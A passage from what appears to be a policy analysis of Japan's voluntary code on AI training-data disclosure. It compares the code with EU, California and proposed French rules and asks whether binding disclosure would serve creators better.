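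The use of a starting address also weakens ABEJA's refusal. If someone typed in the newspaper's home page, ABEJA knew at least one domain it would crawl, and a typical inquiry under the code concerns only a domain. A saved list of starting addresses would often be enough to answer yes to such an inquiry, but not to answer no, because a crawler can follow links to other sites. ABEJA's explanation would be more convincing if it said whether it had kept such a list.

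ABEJA might also be able to find a work without an address. If it still has the text, it could search for an unusual sentence from a novel. Finding an illustrator's drawing would take image-matching software. ABEJA would have to go beyond the code to offer this kind of search.

Not holding URLs is also no reason for ABEJA to withhold the developer's name if it builds a service on another company's model.

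For existing datasets, a company can't recover addresses that nobody saved. That reason becomes less persuasive with each new dataset, since the company can choose to save the addresses, which take up little space compared with the pages. If a company accepted the code and gave the same reason every year, the addresses would be missing because it kept failing to save them.

### Searching public datasets instead

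ABEJA tells people to search the datasets it has made public. This can be better than an individual inquiry, because a creator can search without preparing legal action, making a pledge or trusting the company's answer. She can also search for the work itself, not only its web address.

A training dataset may be far too large for an ordinary computer, and a novelist who wants to check for her work may not know how to search one. She also can't search the part that ABEJA hasn't published, so finding nothing in the public part doesn't show that the company never used her work.

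Some developers of open models provide tools for searching their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, publishes the training data for its OLMo language models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, which finds long passages that appear word for word in both a model's answer and its training data. It searches trillions of tokens and returns results within seconds.

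OLMoTrace shows that a developer can make the full training text of a large language model searchable if it keeps the data and builds an index. It doesn't show that every company could do this cheaply, especially one with many models and data under confidential licences. A match with a document also doesn't prove that the model's answer came from it, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of places. The tool would miss a close paraphrase and can't search for drawings.

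A Japanese creator can also check Common Crawl's index, since many developers start from its archive. But 石原 says that only about 5% of the text in Common Crawl is Japanese, and that Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from each domain. SB Intuitions built its own crawler partly to collect more from useful Japanese sites. A small Japanese website could therefore be missing from Common Crawl and still be in a Japanese developer's training data.

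### How the filings compare with disclosure elsewhere

Companies were secretive about training data well before the Japanese code. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies and added indicators about how they acquire data.

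The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from the new indicators and the first-time inclusion of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. Google was in the middle.

IBM's score is evidence that a commercial developer can reveal a lot about its models without damaging its business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies and may gain more from openness than Google would. The index doesn't measure whether a company will answer a question about a particular website, so a high score wouldn't necessarily help an illustrator.

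It also predates the code by eight months, so it can't show whether the code has changed anything. Google's filing suggests that the code has had a small effect, since Google has now published its reasons for refusing and rights holders can challenge them. Japan's digital minister, Furukawa, said on 23 October that the government would follow up on the filings and update the code as needed, according to 春夏冬. The Digital Agency is also considering whether to add other guidelines, including the code, to its rules for government use of generative AI. If it does, refusing inquiries could start to have consequences for companies that want to sell AI services to the government.

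## Would a binding disclosure rule serve creators better?

A binding rule would probably serve creators in Japan better than the code, mainly because companies such as Google and ABEJA could no longer choose what to answer. How much it would help depends on copyright law. In the European Union, an illustrator who had opted out of AI training can establish most of an infringement claim by proving that a developer crawled her site. In Japan, the same fact usually proves only copying that Article 30-4 allows.

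### Opting out in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works, including commercial AI developers, on two conditions that Japan's Article 30-4 lacks. The developer must have lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have reserved the right to mine it. For works on the web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of a suitable way to reserve that right, and many site owners use robots.txt.

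The EU's 2024 AI Act builds on this opt-out. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and respecting these opt-outs. In *アメリカ合衆国と欧州におけるAIと著作権をめぐる議論の最新動向*, the lawyer Takashi Nakazaki (2026) contrasts this approach of making rules in advance with that of the United States, which mostly leaves courts to decide afterwards whether training was fair use.

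Suppose an illustrator's site has blocked AI crawlers since 2023 and a commercial developer copies her drawings in 2025. Under EU law, the Article 4 exception doesn't cover that copying. She would have to prove that the developer took the drawings and that her reservation was in place at the time, but not what the developer wanted the model to do. In Japan she would have to prove the copying and either an enjoyment purpose or unreasonable harm.

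### The EU's training-content summary

Article 53 also requires these companies to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In it, companies report their sources by type: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. They name the large public datasets but can describe private ones in general terms.

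The template is most specific about websites. The company names its crawlers, gives the period of collection, and lists the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

This list is the main thing the Japanese outline lacks, since the government's sample answer about web crawling is just "Conducted". A newspaper or a big illustration platform has a good chance of appearing on an EU list, unlike an illustrator with forty drawings on her own site. If a developer crawled ten million domains, it would list one million of them. Her site could easily be among the other nine million, so its absence from the list would tell her almost nothing about whether the developer used her drawings.

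An inquiry under Principle 2 of the Japanese code could be more useful to her because she can ask about any domain, however small, though the company can decline. The EU list is compulsory but leaves out most small sites.

The summaries are public, so creators in Japan can read them too. They should cover the large American developers that sell models in Europe, although models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They will be less help with Japanese developers. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the expert panel's November 2025 meeting, one member said that very few Japanese companies provide foundation models that EU law would cover.

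The EU duty also has a gap for the kind of training that Article 30-4 is least likely to permit. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies another company's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning an image generator on one artist's drawings uses a tiny fraction of that. The person doing it would normally not have to publish a summary, even if their only aim was to reproduce the artist's characters.

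### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as the journalist Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

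The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler (2026) interprets them as a sign of active enforcement. There is no known fine over a training summary yet, which isn't surprising after four months.

Gao also reports that the Commission has opened a complaint tool that any person or company can use. An illustrator could report a developer that published no summary, or one whose summary looked false. This is an advantage over the Japanese code, under which the secretariat checks only that a company's page exists. But under the AI Act's recitals, the office is not supposed to assess training data work by work, so it won't investigate whether the data included her drawings. She also wouldn't receive any fine the developer paid.

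### California's summary

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Unlike the EU rule, AB 2013 clearly applies to people who substantially change a system by fine-tuning it.

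The statute sets no penalty, though the state's unfair competition law may provide one. The AI company xAI sued to block the statute in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

| | Japan | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company train without permission? | Generally yes, and owners have no opt-out | Yes, with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out | Courts decide under federal fair use |
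| Must it disclose its training data? | No | Yes, for general-purpose models | Yes, for generative AI systems open to the public |
| What would a creator learn about websites? | Crawler names, and whether the company crawled the web | Crawler names and the largest domains | Sources or owners of datasets, in summary |
| Can she ask about one address? | Yes, if the company accepts Principle 2 or 3 | The company has no duty to answer | The company has no duty to answer |
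| Does the rule reach a small fine-tuned model? | Yes, but only voluntarily | Usually not | Yes |
| What is the penalty? | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None in the statute itself |

None of the three gives a creator a list of works. She won't learn from any of them whether a particular drawing survived filtering, whether the developer used it in the original training or in later fine-tuning, or whether staff knew a source was a pirate site. California's law comes closest to covering purpose, because a developer has to describe how its datasets serve the system's intended purpose, but "to improve image quality" would probably be enough. So a Japanese copy of either law would still leave her without the facts she needs most to get past Article 30-4.

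### Presuming that a developer used the work

French senators have proposed a different remedy, which would shift the burden of proof to AI providers. Under their bill, a court in a civil case would presume that a provider had used a protected work once an indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could then try to prove that it hadn't. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) quotes the wording.

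Under the bill, a visitor log showing that a company's AI crawler had downloaded an illustrator's image files might be enough evidence, as might a near-copy of one of her drawings. She wouldn't need the company to answer a question first. The bill gives her no new right over her work, as the French law firm Dreyfus (2026) notes, and only makes her existing rights easier to enforce.

The idea came from a report that the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun wrote for the French culture ministry's copyright council, according to CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. Talks between rights holders and AI companies had failed to produce an agreement. In its summary of the bill, the French Senate says the sponsors want to correct the imbalance of information between the two sides and hope this will push both to negotiate.

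Laure Darcos, Agnès Evren and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’exploitation des contenus culturels* on 12 December 2025. According to Szczepanski (2026), in *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works*, the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, gave a generally favourable opinion in March 2026. It found no conflict with the constitution or EU law but suggested changes. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April, by which time its title referred to a presumption of "use" instead of "exploitation".

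The bill has been stuck in the National Assembly since. The Assembly's culture committee left the Senate's text unchanged in early June, but deputies ran out of time to debate it on 11 June, to the annoyance of the authors' society La Scam. The committee then voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026), but the Assembly ran out of time again the next day. The presumption is therefore not law, and no court has tested it.

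Journal du Net's opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) argues that the bill would demand impossible proof of a negative, increase lawsuits and penalise French AI. The French developer Mistral and the industry body Afnum also oppose it, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Industry groups have warned that some models could be withdrawn from France, but *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) notes that they gave no examples.

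The objection that developers would have to prove a negative is partly right, since even a developer that kept its whole dataset can't easily rule out a cropped or redrawn copy. But the creator first has to produce some indication that the work was used, so suspicion alone wouldn't be enough.

The lawsuits are also a fair worry, but the sponsors' plan relies on the threat of them. A company that can win by staying silent has little reason to negotiate a licence. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in the law journal *La Semaine juridique*, defends the bill by arguing that secrecy about training data keeps owners from exercising their right to a legal remedy.

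### What a presumption would change in Japan

A Japanese court can already presume dependence from a very close resemblance, so a presumption of use would do little to help a creator's claim over a near-identical output. It would help more with a claim over the training itself, where the creator may have no similar output and must prove what happened on the developer's computers.

The French rule would also give developers a reason to save the addresses they crawl, even if no law required it. Under the code, ABEJA can decline inquiries because it doesn't hold the addresses it crawled. Under the French rule, a company in that position would risk losing on the question of use because it couldn't rebut the presumption.

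But the presumption would cover only whether the drawings were used. A Japanese developer could concede that it had copied them and still rely on Article 30-4. This matters less in France, where an owner who has opted out can defeat the mining exception by proving the copying. To help an illustrator much in Japan, the rule would also have to cover purpose. For example, a developer that fine-tuned a model mainly on one artist's work might have to prove that it wasn't trying to reproduce her expression. The developer, rather than the artist, has the instructions and test results that would settle this.

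### The case for legislation in Japan

Members of the expert panel doubted from the start that the companies that matter most would follow a voluntary rule. According to the November 2025 summary, one worried that Japanese companies would face all the pressure to comply while the biggest platforms ignored the guidelines, or appeared to follow them while giving explanations in place of compliance. Google's filing eleven months later fits the second possibility quite well. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reports the same doubt about major overseas companies among Japanese internet users.

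The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, called the code toothless two days after the panel approved it. It complained that the text strongly reflected what companies wanted and neglected the protection of rights. The paper speaks for an opposition party, but it is right that the code is toothless. A rights holder whose inquiry goes unanswered or gets a false answer has no remedy under the code.

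The AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate AI cases but sets no penalty for companies that don't cooperate. In November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group recorded that some businesses had not cooperated with such investigations, according to the news article *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The group didn't name the companies or say what the investigations were about, so this isn't evidence about training data in particular. The lack of cooperation still makes it harder to assume that companies will answer an illustrator.

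The newspaper association wants more than disclosure. In comments to the government in November 2025, it said it had repeatedly asked AI companies to seek permission to use news content and had seen no improvement. It was especially concerned about "zero-click" searches, in which people read an AI answer and never visit the publisher's site. It called new legislation urgent because publishers use the income from site visits to pay for further reporting.

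One panel member proposed adding a limited opt-out to copyright law. The rules that accompany the Copyright Act already require search engines to respect robots.txt and paywalls, and the member thought at least the same should apply to generative AI. The member also wanted the government to look at training on pirated copies. Of the ideas for Japan, the opt-out would probably help creators most, because confirmation that an address was crawled would be much more useful to them.

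Some public comments suggested smaller steps. The Cabinet Office's summary of the comments includes a proposal to start work on legislation if a certain number of companies don't follow the code. Another comment called for real sanctions when a company's explanation is inadequate or false. A law that punished only false statements would place little burden on honest companies and let creators put more trust in the answers they get, but a company could avoid it by saying very little.

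### The case against

Cost is the most common objection. Commenters warned that heavy obligations would discourage start-ups from entering the market and make Japanese developers less competitive. Some feared that foreign companies would avoid Japan and leave people there without the best AI systems, much as the French industry now warns.

Compliance would cost some developers more than others. A company that already prepares an EU summary could publish a translation in Japan for very little, while developers that serve only Japan would have to prepare one from scratch. If the government failed to enforce the law abroad, domestic companies would bear most of the burden, which is the opposite of what the law's supporters want. An exemption for small developers would reduce the cost, but it could also exempt people who fine-tune models on a single artist's work.

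In its January 2026 comments, the Japan Association of New Economy objected even to the code's separate reporting format and asked the government to let companies use the corporate governance and securities reports they already publish. That would save listed companies some work, but it wouldn't help with unlisted start-ups, and few illustrators would think to look in a securities report.

Trade secrecy is a stronger argument against requiring a complete list of sources than against requiring a list of the largest domains, because a complete list would reveal more about how a developer chooses its data. A company that has to publish a list of the largest domains in Europe can hardly claim that the same list is a secret in Japan.

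A code can also be changed faster than a statute. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the panel, said in August that one advantage of soft law is that the government can update it flexibly as practice and social needs change. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Okumura similarly expected the code to improve gradually, since nobody yet knows exactly what information companies should provide. If the Diet had written the domain question into a statute in 2026, it might have locked in a format that developers would soon find useless or easy to evade.

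A statute doesn't have to contain the details, though. Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the duty in a sentence and leaves the template to the AI Office, which can revise it without returning to the European Parliament. Japan could do the same with a cabinet order or guidelines. Since a short law would still allow quick revisions, the need for them is a weak argument against legislating.

In the first filings under the code, Google and ABEJA publicly refused inquiries and stayed on the list of companies, which suggests that the code puts less pressure on companies than some have claimed. Watanabe thinks it is too risky for companies to ignore even without penalties, and one commenter argued that publishing the list made the code no different from compulsory regulation.

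### What the government is preparing

Before adopting the code, the secretariat added a passage to Principles 2 and 3 acknowledging that the present version is incomplete and that the aim is to find a better balance over time. In August it promised continuous review and left open the possibility of legislation, but it gave no date and no test for deciding that the code had failed. Many refusals would be one obvious sign of failure, but nobody could count them unless creators sent inquiries and reported the results.

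Sekiguchi reported in June that the 2026 intellectual property plan includes work on civil remedies and collective enforcement. This work could matter as much to an illustrator as more disclosure. If collective enforcement let an association act for its members, a hundred illustrators could share the cost of one lawyer and one application for a developer's records. The government has not yet turned this work into a bill.

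The only AI bill in preparation does not address training data, at least as officials have outlined it. On 27 November 2026, a government panel presented an outline of amendments to the AI Promotion Act that would strengthen the state's powers and introduce penalties. Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026). The government plans to submit the bill to the Diet.

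日本時事新聞 described an earlier version, which the working group presented on 18 November, in more detail. It had five items:

- a duty to take safety measures;
- reports to the government about serious harm;
- government recommendations and orders;
- penalties for failing to report or obey an order;
- a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute.

None of these mentions copyright or training data. The working group limited the new rules to dangers such as cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and considered it inappropriate to regulate all AI risks in one law. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover problems in other fields. For creators, those are the Copyright Act and the code.

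The design is still relevant to creators. The working group wanted the law to cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent, and to punish companies for ignoring the government's requests and recommendations, not for developing or using AI. It also wanted officials to take account of trade secrets and foreign rules. A disclosure law could work in the same way, penalizing only companies that refused to answer a legitimate inquiry after an official had told them to. So the government has already accepted most of the features that opponents of binding disclosure call unworkable, though for another kind of risk.

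There is no sign that any public body is reviewing Article 30-4. The Cultural Council's subcommittee on copyright policy began a new term on 27 August 2026, two days after the government adopted the code. The agenda for its first meeting, in the Agency for Cultural Affairs' *第26期 文化審議会 著作権分科会 政策小委員会（第1回）を開催します* (2026), listed hearings on measures against piracy and a discussion of what to examine during the term. The agenda didn't mention AI training, though the subcommittee could take it up under the second item.
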